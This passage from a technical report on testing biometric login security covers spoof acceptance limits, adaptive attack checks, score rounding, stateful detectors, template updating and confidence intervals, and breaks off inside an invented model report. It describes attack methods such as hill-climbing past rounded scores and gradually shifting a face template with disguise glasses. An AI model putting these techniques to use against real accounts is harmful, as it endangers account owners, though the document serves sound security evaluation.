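| Outcome: accepted, rejected or unreadable | To apply either counting rule |
| Number of comparisons in the transaction | To convert transactions to attempts |

The basic curve would need even less data. Because the laboratory completes all ten transactions regardless of the outcome, it can reduce each person's results to the number of the first accepted transaction, or "never" if none was accepted. That takes 15 entries for one species and 210 for all 14.

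The full table also shows what would happen if a rule required repeated acceptance, since testing continues after the first success. It should come with a count of the preparatory tries, which the log has to include anyway.

Privacy is no obstacle if the laboratory refers to participants by code, because the FIDO Alliance forbids only the disclosure of their identities and other personal information. Using codes for the species of fake would similarly keep attackers from learning which material worked. ISO/IEC already allows public summaries to leave out how the laboratory made its fakes.

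Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* reports that an independent laboratory has to measure an Android phone's SAR for the compliance report. The manufacturer could ask that laboratory for the same table. A buyer can learn very little from the class alone about how many accounts are at risk.

### Why laboratories test this way

A fixed test is easier to repeat. If two laboratories use the same recipes and make ten presentations per fake, a difference between their results is more likely to come from the products. If testers could change the attack after every failure, a poor result might only mean that the tester was more inventive. The FIDO Alliance's secretariat reviews the species of fake that each laboratory selects to keep them roughly equivalent. Even so, ISO/IEC warns that fake-detection rates aren't necessarily comparable between similar tests or reproducible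 by another laboratory. An open-ended search for attacks would make the rates even harder to compare and reproduce.

Testing also takes time and money. The FIDO Alliance's 2,100 transactions take up to 17.5 hours at the recommended maximum of 30 seconds each, and testers must also make 210 fakes and recruit 15 people. ISO/IEC says it has separate rules for mobile devices partly because their short development times can limit the time and money for testing. Manufacturers often build one biometric component into many models, so a single test may serve them all. But each model could set its own lockout limit, which is a reason to leave lockouts out of that test and check them when certifying the finished device, as the FIDO Alliance does.

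Finally, other evaluations already include a search for ways around the detector. ISO/IEC describes a Common Criteria evaluation as starting with a functional test, in which the evaluator can use a standard set of fakes to check that the detector performs well enough. The evaluator tries to get around the detector only after this test, in a vulnerability assessment. On this view, a fixed set of fakes is a screening test, and having an expert spend weeks on a product that fails it would be wasteful.

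These are good reasons to keep a fixed test at the core of certification, but they don't justify withholding the results for each person. The laboratory has already made those presentations, and a table of coded outcomes would make its work easier to compare with another laboratory's.

The laboratory could add a small adaptive test to the fixed one. The tester would use the two most successful species and could change the presentation after every try, carrying over whatever worked to the next person. With 15 people and ten transactions per person for each species, this would add 300 transactions, or at most two and a half hours of presentations. To measure the effect of adapting, the laboratory would replace any worn-out fakes with fresh copies, then compare the new curves with those for the same species in the fixed test.

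### The dispute over 7%

Google chose 7% because, as Mohan wrote in 2018, most fingerprint systems already had a spoof acceptance rate of about that level. He considered it a suitable starting point for other biometrics and added that Google might lower the limit as sensors and software improved. The limit for Android's strongest class is still 7%.

In 2023, executives at two biometrics companies criticized the limit in Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs*. Frances Zelazny of Anonybit called 7% "very very high", and Jay Meier of FaceTec called the specification "laughably bad". The article reports that an error rate closer to 1% would deserve the label "strong". Google replied that manufacturers choose which class to build, and that it strongly recommends telling users the class and the risk. The reply didn't address the complaint that a phone at 7% gets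 the same label as one at 1% or below.

Both critics work for companies that sell biometric technology, so they have a commercial interest in how buyers judge the biometrics built into phones. The article also wrongly calls the limit an APCER, which counts fakes that get past the fake detector, whereas Android's SAR counts only those that also match the owner. With fakes good enough to meet Android's validity rule, the two figures should usually be close, so the mistake doesn't undermine the criticism.

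A 1% limit would make a thief with only a few tries much less likely to succeed. If all accounts were alike and tries independent, a thief with five tries would succeed 5% of the time at an acceptance rate of 1%, compared with 30% at 7%. The lower limit would also remove most of the ambiguity about accounts, because a phone could accept at most one of the 150 transactions and still pass, and one acceptance can't break more than one account. But 150 transactions are too few to enforce this limit fairly. If transactions were independent, a phone whose true rate was exactly 1% would fail about 44% of the time by chance, so laboratories would need much larger tests or vendors would have to aim well below the limit.

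A lower limit helps less against someone who lives with the owner. With a constant 1% chance of success per try, such an attacker would still break into 78% of accounts over the example phone's 150 tries in a month, compared with nearly all of them at 7%. If the 1% came entirely from a few people who are easy to copy, most accounts would survive the month. Buyers could not tell from either the current limit or the stricter one that the critics want which of these cases applied to their phone.

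## Checking that the attack was strong enough

Suppose an attacker makes 150 tries on each of 20 accounts and breaks into only one. The product may be very secure, or the attack may have had a bug, used poor material or suited a different kind of system. The compromise curve is nearly flat in either case.

Researchers who study image classifiers met this problem years ago with adversarial examples, which are images altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but enough that a classifier gets them wrong. In this field, an "adaptive attack" is one designed for a particular defence, whether or not it learns from earlier tries. Almost no new defences were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, but nearly all were by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all 13 published defences they picked, although almost all had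 come with adaptive tests. Defenders had often reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. The attacks that worked were simpler than the ones the defenders had tried.

A tester can catch most weak attacks with five checks, starting with the cheapest.

### Turn the defence off

The tester first runs the attack with the defence switched off. If the product doesn't allow this, the tester can use a similar undefended system, as *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a survey, recommends. For example, if hill-climbing can't break into accounts even when the system returns exact scores, its failure against rounded scores is not evidence that rounding works.

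An attack may fail here because its software is faulty, its material is poor, or the matcher can stop it without help. To find out which, the tester can send the owner's sample through the attacker's channel. If the system accepts it much less often than it accepts the owner, the equipment is probably at fault. The tester can also lower the matcher's threshold in steps until the attack starts to work. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses a similar test for image classifiers, which should do no better than random guessing if the attacker may distort an image heavily enough.

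Testers have to create a new attack for the test with the defence off. A recording tuned to get through a noise filter may depend on that filter, so replaying it without the filter could make a strong attack look broken.

### Add tries, then add feedback

Since C(k) can't fall within one run, the tester needs separate runs with different budgets to check that more tries help. An attacker who plans for 200 tries should finish with at least as many broken accounts as one who plans for 100, since they could copy the shorter attack and stop. This comparison uses only the final values, because the attacker with the larger budget may be behind after 100 tries while still collecting scores.

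If the attack does clearly worse with the larger budget, it may be undoing its own progress, or the product may have started blocking it partway through. Plotting the score against the try number helps tell these apart. A score that climbs and then fluctuates suggests the attack's steps are too large, while one that suddenly disappears suggests a block.

An attack can pass this check and still be weak. *RobustBlack* (2024) tested image classifiers trained to resist attacks and found that five times as many iterations raised one attack's success rate only from 10.5% to 12.7%. A robust classifier would produce this pattern, but so would an attack whose search got stuck.

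More feedback should also never make the best attack worse, because an attacker who sees scores can ignore them. Hill-climbing against NIST's fingerprint program failed this check. At the short budget, it broke into at most 27% of accounts, while submitting strangers' fingerprints, which requires no scores, broke into about 63%. Reporting 27% as the risk when scores are revealed would understate that risk by more than half. This kind of failure suggests that the attack uses the feedback incorrectly or leaves most of it unused.

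*Towards Achieving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Feature Consistency Across Bit Planes* (2020) applies the same check to attackers who can see inside the classifier. These attackers can calculate the gradient, the direction of change that raises the score fastest, so they should beat attackers who see only the output. If they don't, the defence may have made the gradient unreliable without making the classifier harder to fool. One of the 13 defences that Tramèr's team broke was designed to do this, by making the classifier's internal activity jump after tiny changes to the image. The team found that attacks using only scores or decisions worked against some defences for which the gradient was of little use.

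### Design an attack for this defence

The tester should include at least one attack designed for the defence being tested. If the product blurs each picture before matching it, the attacker should practise on a copy that also blurs pictures. If the defence has several parts, it helps to find out which one provides most of the protection. Tramèr and colleagues often broke a complicated defence by defeating only one or two of its parts.

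Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, built a filter that adds noise to every voice recording to drown out an attacker's alterations. They tested it against attackers who took the filter into account and attackers who didn't. They had started from an older filter that adds noise and then removes it, and found that adding the noise provided most of the protection, so an attacker could concentrate on that stage. Some of the noise in the new filter is random, so the same recording can get different scores. Attackers usually counter a random defence by averaging over many draws, which is easy on their own copy of the system but uses up a live try for each draw.

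By contrast, the attacks in the competition described in *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) weren't tailored to any entry. The organisers prepared the attack images in advance, using a stand-in face model. The winning recognition system blurred each picture slightly, and one impersonation attack succeeded against it only 6.1% of the time. Attacks prepared this way allow a fair comparison between entries, but they don't show how well the blur would work against an attacker who had planned for it.

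If the tailored attack does no better than the general ones, the defence may be strong or the tester may have misunderstood it. It helps to have a second person design an attack independently. The report should also describe the ideas that failed, so that readers can see what the testers didn't try. Tramèr's team found that most earlier work left these descriptions out.

### Combine the attacks account by account

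Two attacks with similar success rates may break different accounts. In this invented test, each attack gets 50 tries on each of ten accounts, and the tester resets the accounts in between:

| Attack | Accounts broken | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 50% |
| Either | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70% |

A tester who reported only the better attack would say that half of the ten accounts survived, when only three withstood both attacks. An attacker who doesn't know which attack works on which account may need 100 tries to break into 70% of them, so the combined success rate belongs at 100 tries on the curve. If that rate is far above the best single attack's, neither attack is close to the strongest possible, and the tester should look for a single attack that breaks into all the accounts that either one can.

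The face recognition competition shows why this matters when comparing products. These are the success rates of two impersonation attacks against the two best teams' systems:

| System | Attack that alters small patches | Attack that uses several image scales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winner | 19.8% | 6.1% |
| Runner-up | 13.9% | 10.9% |

The winner is weaker than the runner-up against one attack and stronger against the other. If both attacks targeted the same pairs of people, an attacker who used both would succeed on between 19.8% and 25.9% of pairs against the winner, and between 13.9% and 24.7% against the runner-up. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell which system is safer against that attacker without results for each pair.

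### Rounded scores

Rounding match scores is the simplest defence against attackers who learn from them. BioAPI, an industry specification for biometric software, called for rounding to protect against hill-climbing. But Adler (2005) reports in *Vulnerabilities in Biometric Encryption Systems* that a modified hill-climbing attack still works on face recognition when each rounding level corresponds to a 10% change in match confidence.

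Suppose the system rounds scores down to a multiple of 10. If the true score rises from 64 to 65, the system still reports 60, so the attacker can't see the improvement. Adler's attack first makes part of the image worse, until the true score falls just below 60 and the system reports 50. A small improvement elsewhere in the image then raises the reported score back to 60, so the attacker can see that it helped. Each step takes extra tries to find the point where the reported score drops. If that takes seven tries and the attacker then compares five possible changes, a step takes 12 tries.

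A tester who used only ordinary hill-climbing would therefore overestimate how well rounding protects against attack. The Common Criteria evaluators assumed that rounding makes an attack 100 times slower, but a tester can measure the slowdown by running the modified attack with exact scores, with several levels of rounding, and with only a yes-or-no answer. If coarser rounding appears to help the attacker, the attack on the finer scores needs to be improved. Adler's result doesn't extend to steps much larger than 10%, so a product that reports only "low", "medium" and "high" needs to be tested separately.

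A tester who is told that a product gives no score should also check whether an attacker could calculate one. Biometric encryption, for example, locks a secret code inside the template, and only a close enough sample should release it. Adler built a simplified version for faces, with a 20-bit secret (face data can't hide a long one), and calculated a substitute score from how well the decoded bits agreed with each other. Within about 2,500 steps, the attack reached a perfect score of 1, while other pictures of the rightful person typically scored 0.82 to 0.86. The attacker had the template and the software, so no lockout applied. Adler didn't present this as a break of any product.

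### Detectors that look for related tries

Another kind of defence, called stateful detection, keeps a record of past submissions and looks for a series that belongs to one attack. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) tests a two-stage detector on image classifiers. The first stage compares random patches of each new image with patches of earlier ones. Once the first stage has found at least 15 related images, the second checks whether their scores are correlated over time, as they would be if someone were using each answer to choose the next image.

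On average, the detector identified an attack within 20 queries (images submitted to the classifier) on a set of small pictures and within 45 on a set of larger photographs. A phone that locks after five failures would stop the attacker long before that. The detector could matter more for an online service that returns scores, where the attacks described earlier need 50 to 100 scores.

The average false alarm rate was 0% for the small pictures and 6% for the photographs, but the paper defines this rate both as the share of innocent queries that the detector flags and as the share of flagged queries that are innocent. With 7,000 innocent images and 50 attack queries in a sequence, 6% would mean 420 false alarms by the first definition and about three by the second. A service would need to know which definition the 6% uses before switching the detector on.

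Most of the attacks used no knowledge of the detector. Four of the five main attacks were ordinary, and the fifth was designed to evade an older detector called Blacklight. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues used OARS, a method that probes a detector to learn how much random noise an attacker must add to escape it. They ran it on 20 images from each set, with up to 50,000 queries per image. It never succeeded against the new detector's first stage, but on the photographs it beat Blacklight 35% or 55% of the time, depending on the underlying attack. The underlying attacks need 20,000 to 35,000 queries even with no defence, so the 50,000-query limit was high enough to make the failure informative. However, no attack in the study targeted the second stage.

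The results may not carry over to biometrics, for two reasons. First, someone attacking an image classifier has to stay close to the original picture, which makes the queries resemble each other, but an impostor facing a face matcher doesn't. Second, the attack on Amazon's face service by Kim and colleagues uses 100 faces chosen in advance to be as unrelated as possible, partly because a provider can detect step-by-step searches. A detector that looks for similar images and drifting scores could miss this attack entirely. The detector from Habib's team, described earlier, looks for tries that differ too much, so it might do better.

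Rightful users are the other difficulty, because their repeated tries look alike, showing the same face against the same background. Lee's team tested the detector on 100 sequences of stills from camera footage for each classifier and had no false alarms, while Blacklight on its default settings flagged nearly all of them. But the scene in front of a fixed camera doesn't react to the classifier's answers. A rightful user who is rejected moves into better light and tries again, so their scores may rise steadily, as an attacker's would. A biometric test of this detector should include people retrying after real rejections.

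### Altered scores

A system can also return misleading scores while leaving its decisions unchanged. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (February 2026) showed how an attacker can get around AAA-linear, an earlier defence of this kind. AAA-linear divides the range of scores into intervals and reverses the order within each one, so that an improvement looks like a setback. An attacker who knows this can search in the opposite direction. Their proposed replacement, Dashed Line Defense, reverses the order in some narrow bands and keeps it in others, so the attacker can't tell whether a higher score is a real improvement.

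The researchers attacked 1,000 images with up to 2,500 queries each. The table shows the share of images that one classifier got wrong:

| Attack | No defence | AAA-linear | Dashed Line Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard search | 98.4% | 26.6% | 27.7% |
| Reverses direction when stuck | 94.1% | 77.8% | 28.1% |
| Sometimes accepts an apparent setback | 63.6% | 29.2% | 35.2% |
| Accepts setbacks less and less often | 41.9% | 38.1% | 39.1% |

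The two defences look equally good under the standard search, but the attack that reverses direction nearly triples the success rate against AAA-linear. A test therefore needs an attack designed for the defence.

Fu and colleagues treat the 39.1% in the bottom row as the worst case for Dashed Line Defense, but the attack behind that figure is weak. With no defence, it succeeds on only 41.9% of images, against 98.4% for the standard search. The defence lowered its success rate by less than three percentage points, so a stronger attack that copes equally well with misleading scores might succeed much more often. All four attacks are also variants of one search method, and the table doesn't give their combined success rate. An attacker who tried all four on each image, with up to 10,000 queries, would have succeeded on at least 39.1% of images and possibly on all of them.

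A biometric attacker might be able to get around Dashed Line Defense. Fu's team proves that the standard search will rarely succeed against a random version of the defence, even with unlimited queries, but the proof assumes that each step changes the true score only slightly. Attacks that calculate a template from a batch of scores submit unrelated faces instead, and they don't compare each score with the last. Kim's team already had to estimate similarities from Amazon's confidence scores, so their method tolerates some error. Whether it could tolerate this defence depends on how far a vendor is willing to distort its product's scores, which a tester would have to measure. The defence does nothing against attackers who see only a yes or no, as its designers acknowledge.

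### Systems that update their templates

People's faces change, so some systems add each accepted sample to the owner's template. Getting one sample accepted may therefore make the attacker's next one more likely to be accepted, even if the attacker learns nothing. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) studied an attacker who exploits this by wearing patterned glasses that make their face resemble the victim's, then gradually reducing the disguise as the template shifts towards their own face. Eventually the system accepts the attacker without glasses.

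The study simulated the attack on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, adding the glasses to photographs by software. Each template began with ten pictures of the victim. An attack counted as successful once the system accepted more than half of the attacker's undisguised pictures. These are the results for one face model, with failed submissions included in the count:

| The matcher compares a new face with | After 1 submission | After 3 | After 10 |
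| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The average of the stored samples | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| The closest stored sample | 40% | 93% | 95% |

When the closest-sample matcher gave recent samples more weight, one submission was enough for 86% of the pairs. In these tests, the attacker had a copy of the target's face model. With a different model, success after ten submissions fell to between 5% and 30%, even though the attacker had tuned part of the method on the target system.

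Under a first-acceptance rule, an account counts as broken once the system accepts a disguised attacker's submission. If accepted samples also update the template, the attacker can shift it to gain lasting access without a disguise. That outcome needs its own break event and curve. The tester should run the main comparisons with updating switched off, then run a separate test with it on. The tester must restore the original template before each new run, or the second attack will start on accounts that the first has weakened. The specification should also include how often the owner logs in between tries, because those samples enter the template too.

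*Biometric Backdoors* also proposes a detector. It relies on the attacker's successive samples pushing the template in the same direction, while the owner's usually scatter. The detector caught over 99% of attacks by the second submission. That may be too late for a matcher that uses the closest sample, since one submission could already have given the attacker access. The researchers tested the detector only on the original attack, not on one designed to evade it, and many image defences have failed that kind of test.

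### What rightful users pay

For every defence, the tester should measure the effect on rightful users at the same settings as the attack test, because a product that rejected everyone would have a perfectly flat curve. One entry in the face recognition competition had an equal error rate of 39% on unaltered pictures, so its results under attack hardly matter. The tester should also find out whether someone could use the defence against those users.

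| Defence | What to measure on rightful users | How someone could misuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lockout | Share of owners locked out in a month, and for how long | Failing on purpose in the owner's name |
| Detector for related tries | Share of owners flagged, especially after real rejections | Submitting a suspicious series to get the account suspended |
| Rounded or altered scores | Errors in any later step that uses the score, such as staff review | Pushing up the workload of reviewers |
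| Template updating, with a detector | Changes in the FRR over time, and the share of genuine updates refused | Filling the template with samples that crowd out the owner |

A product's average FRR can be very low even if it often rejects some owners. An owner whom the system rejects half the time has about a 3% chance of failing five times in a row, if tries are independent. At ten logins a day, that person would trigger a five-failure lockout roughly every three days. In the template study, the detector's equal error rate was about 5% to 8% overall but 11% to 15% for updates in which the owner wore glasses or sunglasses. The detector would reject more of those owners' genuine updates, so the system might adapt to them more slowly.

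Setting a detector also means trading missed attacks against false alarms. Tremoço and colleagues report that the most sensitive detector in the competition missed 0.16% of altered images but wrongly flagged 17% of clean ones. Another flagged 0.43% of clean images but missed 8.7% of altered ones. At a service with 100,000 genuine logins a day, the first would stop 17,000 and the second 430. If attacks are rare and a successful one does little harm, the less sensitive detector may be the better choice.

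An attacker can lock owners out on purpose without a fake or any skill. If a service permanently locks an account after five failures, someone with a list of 1,000 usernames can lock all of those accounts with 5,000 tries. On a phone, this is a nuisance that ends when the owner enters the PIN, but a customer of a remote service may have to repeat the whole identity check. Template updating can also keep the owner out. In an earlier study cited in *Biometric Backdoors*, the system discarded old samples as new ones arrived, and after ten of the attacker's samples it rejected the owner over 90% of the time. The tester should report how many tries it takes to shut an owner out, how long the owner stays out, and what they have to do to get back in.

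## How many accounts to test, and how to report the result

A laboratory that makes ten tries at each of 15 accounts has 150 results from only 15 people. If one person's face is easy to copy, all ten tries at that account may succeed, and the last nine add very little information. The precision of the result therefore depends mainly on the number of accounts.

*Measuring Verification Device Error Rates* compares such a test to sampling from a crate of biased coins. Each person is a coin with its own chance of landing heads. Flipping one coin a thousand times gives a very good estimate of that coin's chance, but little information about the other coins.

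### What 150 tries are worth

The statistician Schuckers, in *Distribution-Free Statistical Methods for Biometric Performance Evaluation*, gives a formula for the variance of an error rate when each person's results resemble one another. If every account gets the same number of tries, m, it simplifies to

variance = p(1 − p)/N × [1 + (m − 1)r]

where p is the error rate, N is the total number of tries, and r is the correlation between two tries on the same account. Statisticians call the part in square brackets the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the number of independent tries that would be equally informative. With m = 10 and r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so 150 tries are worth about 27.

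A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In the beta model, the correlation r equals 1/(a + b + 1), which is 0.5 for the version with large differences between accounts (a = 0.07, b = 0.93).

| Design | Total tries | Worth if r = 0.1 | Worth if r = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 accounts, 10 tries each | 150 | 79 | 27 |
| 10 accounts, 385 tries each | 3,850 | 98 | 20 |
| 385 accounts, 10 tries each | 3,850 | 2,026 | 700 |

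The second row gives the Android Open Source Project's recommendation for a margin of error of 5 percentage points. The textbook number of independent tries for that margin is also 385 when the true rate is 50%, but the table applies that number to each person. For a spoof acceptance rate of 7%, ten people with 385 tries each would give a margin of under 1 point if all the tries were independent, and about 11 points if r is 0.5. Spreading the same 3,850 tries over 385 people would cut the 11-point margin to about 2 points. The tries would still take 32 hours, but the laboratory would have to recruit 385 people and make fakes of all of them.

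For acceptance rates, *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (Fogliato, Patil and Perona, 2023) recommends the Wilson interval, a standard interval for proportions, adjusted for dependence between tries. Ten acceptances in 150 tries give a 95% interval of 3.7% to 11.8% if the tries are independent. If the 150 tries are worth only 27 independent ones, the interval is 1.7% to 22%.

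Results from different accounts can also depend on each other. If the attacker discovers a trick on the third account and uses it to break the next 17, those 17 successes all rely on one discovery and aren't independent evidence. The tester can avoid this by resetting the attacker to its original knowledge before each account. If carrying knowledge between accounts is part of the attack, the tester needs to run several separate campaigns, ideally with different teams, and count each campaign as one result.

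### Intervals for the share of accounts broken

The cumulative compromise curve avoids the problem of correlated tries, because each account counts once at any k. In the 20-account test, the attacker broke six accounts (30%) within ten tries. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% confidence interval is 12% to 54%. If the true rate were 12%, the attacker would break six or more accounts only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 54%, six or fewer would be equally rare.

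When no account breaks, only the upper limit matters. If the true share is C, the chance that all n accounts survive is (1 − C)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest share that the test can't rule out:

C = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Accounts tested | Upper limit if none break | 95% interval if 30% break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 18% | |
| 20 | 14% | 12% to 54% |
| 50 | 5.8% | 18% to 45% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 21% to 40% |
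| 300 | 1.0% | 25% to 36% |

Even if attackers break into none of the 15 accounts in a test, they could still be able to break into nearly one in five of all the accounts a product protects. To show at 95% confidence that this share is below 1%, a tester needs to test 299 accounts and find no breaks. Testers should decide what they want to claim before they start recruiting, because later analysis can't make up for too few accounts.

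The FIDO Alliance uses 80% confidence for FAR and FRR, so the upper limit becomes 1.61/n instead of 3/n. Testing 15 accounts with none broken would then give an upper limit of about 11%, and 161 would be enough to claim a rate below 1%. At 80% confidence, a product whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes about one time in five, compared with one in twenty at 95%. In the FIDO Alliance's simulation of 298,900 comparisons, a product could make 23 false accepts and still meet the 1 in 10,000 limit, compared with 17 at 95% confidence. 95% is the better choice for a security claim because the customer is the one harmed by a wrong pass.

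For fakes, the FIDO Alliance compares the observed rate with the limit without using an interval, so a product that accepts ten fakes in 150 transactions passes the 7% limit. Under the Alliance's own 80% rule, the product could accept at most seven, even if every transaction were independent. The Alliance's reporting rules include the estimated uncertainty of FAR and FRR, but not of the rate for fakes.

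Fallahi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Reliability of Biometric Datasets*, found that biometric studies very rarely report uncertainty. As a rule of thumb, they divide 370 by an error rate to get the number of comparisons needed to measure that rate to within 10% of its value, at 95% confidence. Measuring a FAR of 1 in 50,000 would take 18.5 million comparisons. This is a minimum, because the rule treats comparisons as independent.

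### Resampling and bands for the whole curve

Some results, such as tries per broken account or a Kaplan–Meier estimate with missing accounts, have no simple formula for their interval. The tester can use the bootstrap instead. For a test of 20 accounts, a computer draws 20 at random, returning each one before drawing the next, and includes each drawn account's complete record of tries. It recalculates the result from this sample and repeats the process at least 1,000 times (the FIDO Alliance's minimum for FAR and FRR). The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the recalculated results.

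Drawing individual tries instead would break up each account's record and make the interval too narrow. If one person contributed several fingers, the tester should draw people rather than fingers, even though the FIDO Alliance's FAR tests may count up to four fingers from one person as separate subjects.

The bootstrap fails when no tested account is broken, because every resample also has a rate of zero. Fogliato and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals can miss the true rate far too often when errors are rare, so the exact interval is safer in these cases.

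An interval at one value of k also says nothing about the rest of the curve. With ten separate 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true curve may be well above 5%. If every account completes its tries, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a band that contains the whole curve at least 95% of the time:

C(k) ± √(ln 40 / 2n)

With 20 accounts, the band extends 30 percentage points either way, so at the tenth try it runs from 0% to 60%. With 100 accounts it extends 14 points, and with 300 it extends 8.

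A tester who cares about only three budgets can get slightly narrower intervals by choosing those budgets in advance and dividing the 5% risk of error equally among them. Each budget then gets a 98.3% interval, which runs from 9% to 59% if six of 20 accounts are broken.

### Comparing two systems

A difference between two error rates needs its own confidence interval. Schuckers compares how often one matcher wrongly rejected people in two groups of 26, with 312 decisions per group. The rates were 0.86% and 2.14%. Although the second rate is two and a half times the first, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 3.8 points higher in the second group to 1.7 points higher in the first. The data therefore don't show which group has the higher underlying rate.

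Ignoring dependence between comparisons can make equally accurate algorithms appear to differ. Fogliato and colleagues simulated two such algorithms on 50 people with five images each, and confidence intervals that treated the comparisons as independent made one algorithm look worse than the other.

It is more efficient to enrol the same people on both systems. In this invented test of 100 people, the attacker breaks 30 accounts on System A and 20 on System B:

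| | Broken on B | Unbroken on B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broken on A | 15 | 15 |
| Unbroken on A | 5 | 65 |

The difference is 10 points. If the two systems had been tested on separate groups of 100 people, the 95% interval would run from −2 to 22 points, which includes zero. With paired results, only the 20 people whose accounts broke on one system but not the other affect the comparison. They split 15 to 5, which gives a narrower interval of 1.5 to 18.5 points. The same method can compare an adaptive attacker with a retrying one on a single system, if the tester resets the accounts between attacks. To bootstrap a paired test, the tester resamples people and keeps each person's two results together.

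### Choosing the best attack on the accounts used to report it

Suppose a laboratory tries 14 species of fake on 15 people, and each species would break 20% of accounts in the long run. Some will do better than that in the test by luck. If the results for different species are independent, the best one will break 39% of accounts on average. A laboratory that reports the result for the most successful species, as the FIDO Alliance requires for acceptance rates, will therefore tend to overstate how well that species works.

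The remedy is to choose the attack on one set of accounts and measure it on another. With 60 volunteers, a tester could compare attacks on 20, then run the most successful one, unchanged, on the other 40 and report those results. If there are too few people for that, the tester can split them into halves, choose an attack on the first half and measure it on the second, then swap the halves and average the two results. The attack chosen may differ between the two rounds, so the average describes the whole procedure of choosing an attack and using it.

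Android's protocol measures the rate with new tries after calibration, but the face used for calibration also appears in the test. A fake tuned to that face may work better on it than on the others, so the tester should calibrate on someone outside the ten.

Developers can introduce the opposite bias by trying several thresholds or software versions against an attack and publishing the results of the one that resisted it best. They also need fresh accounts for the final measurement.

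### Extending the curve past the last try

Adding accounts makes the measured part of the curve more precise but doesn't extend it. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh and Singh, 2026) calls more tasks and more tries per task "not substitutes" and proves that n tries per task generally leave the success rate beyond n tries undetermined, however many tasks there are. The reason, also described in *Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017), is that ten tries per account reveal only the averages of p, p², and so on up to p¹⁰ across accounts, while C(11) also depends on the average of p¹¹.

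If 30% of a very large number of accounts break within ten tries, C(100) can range from 30%, if the rest never break, to 97%, if all accounts are alike. C(1) through C(9) can narrow this range, but usually not to a single number.

Singh and Singh turn these two extremes into a safe range for small tests. If the 95% interval for the share unbroken after n tries runs from L to U, the share unbroken after k tries lies between L^(k/n) and U. In the 20-account test, L is 46% and U is 88%:

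| Tries | 95% range for the share broken |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 12% to 54% |
| 20 | 12% to 79% |
| 100 | 12% to nearly 100% |

A model gives a much narrower estimate, but only by assuming how p varies between accounts. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that fitting the beta model to success counts predicted the results of later tries better than fitting a line to the early part of the curve. An ordinary line fit ignores the fact that points on the curve share the same data and vary in precision. But when Singh and Singh checked the beta model on four sets of mathematics and coding results, it slightly overstated the share of unsolved problems on three and understated it by a factor of more than 85 on the fourth.

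None of this applies to an adaptive attacker, because the safe range assumes that each account's p stays fixed, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude attempts that depend on earlier ones. The curve for an attacker who collects scores can stay flat and then jump, so testers have to run that attacker for the full budget, even if that means using fewer accounts. For retrying attackers, the report should label each figure as a measurement, a range that follows from the data, or a model's forecast.

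### Which people are in the sample

An interval describes the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people, and it applies to the product's users only if the people tested resemble them. The FIDO Alliance's test groups should exclude identical twins and contain nobody under 18, so a narrow interval from such a group is not evidence of the error rate on a teenager's phone.

An overall rate can also hide a group at high risk. Suppose an attacker breaks 4 of 80 accounts in one group (5%) and 6 of 20 in another (30%). A gap this large would arise by chance about once in 250 tests. The overall rate is 10%, but if the product's users are split equally between the groups, the attacker would break 17.5% of their accounts. Testers should report each group separately and weight the overall rate by each group's share of real users.

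Small tests can't reliably show whether some groups are easier to attack than others. Dividing the 15 people in the FIDO Alliance's test into three equal age groups leaves five in each. Even if no account in a group is broken into, the true rate of successful attacks on that group could still be as high as 45%. The Alliance offers an optional demographic test with at least 50 people per group, but it measures only false rejects, so a product can pass it and still be far easier to attack with fakes of older people than of younger ones.

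Checking many groups creates another selection problem, because each added group is another chance for a false alarm. The optional test uses three age groups, two gender groups and three skin-tone groups, eight in all. If each group had a 5% chance of a false alarm and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 34%. The tester should name the groups before the test and confirm any surprising result on new people.

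### A model report

The following report describes an invented product. Both attackers had the same material, made the same first attempt, and faced the same 100 accounts, which the testers reset between the two attacks.

| Test details | |
| --- | --- |
| System | Gatehouse 4.2, face login for a banking app; template updating off |
| Attacker | Replaces the camera data on their own phone; sees a whole-number match score after every try; has public portraits of the owner |
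| Target | 100 adult volunteers, named before the test |
| Break event | First login that the service accepts; one try is one transaction with one comparison |
| Operating point | Threshold 72 out of 100; FAR 0.005% (0.003% to 0.009%); FRR 3.0% (2.1% to 4.1%); 245 other people, resampled by person |
| Practice budget | 2,000 tries on 30 separate accounts, 80 hours of staff time and $4,000 of computing, in March 2026 |
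| Live budget | 150 tries per account, from five failures a day for 30 days; lockout off, but checked on five other accounts |
| Choice of attack | Best fixed list and best adaptive attack out of six candidates on the practice accounts, frozen before the first live try |
| Strength check | With the fake detector off, the adaptive attack broke 29 of the 30 practice accounts |

The brackets in the next table show the exact 95% interval for each figure separately. A 95% band for either whole curve extends 14 points above and below it.

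| Live tries | Accounts broken by the fixed list | Accounts broken by the adaptive attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% (0% to 5%) | 1% (0% to 5%) |
| 5 | 2% (0% to 7%) | 1% (0% to 5%) |
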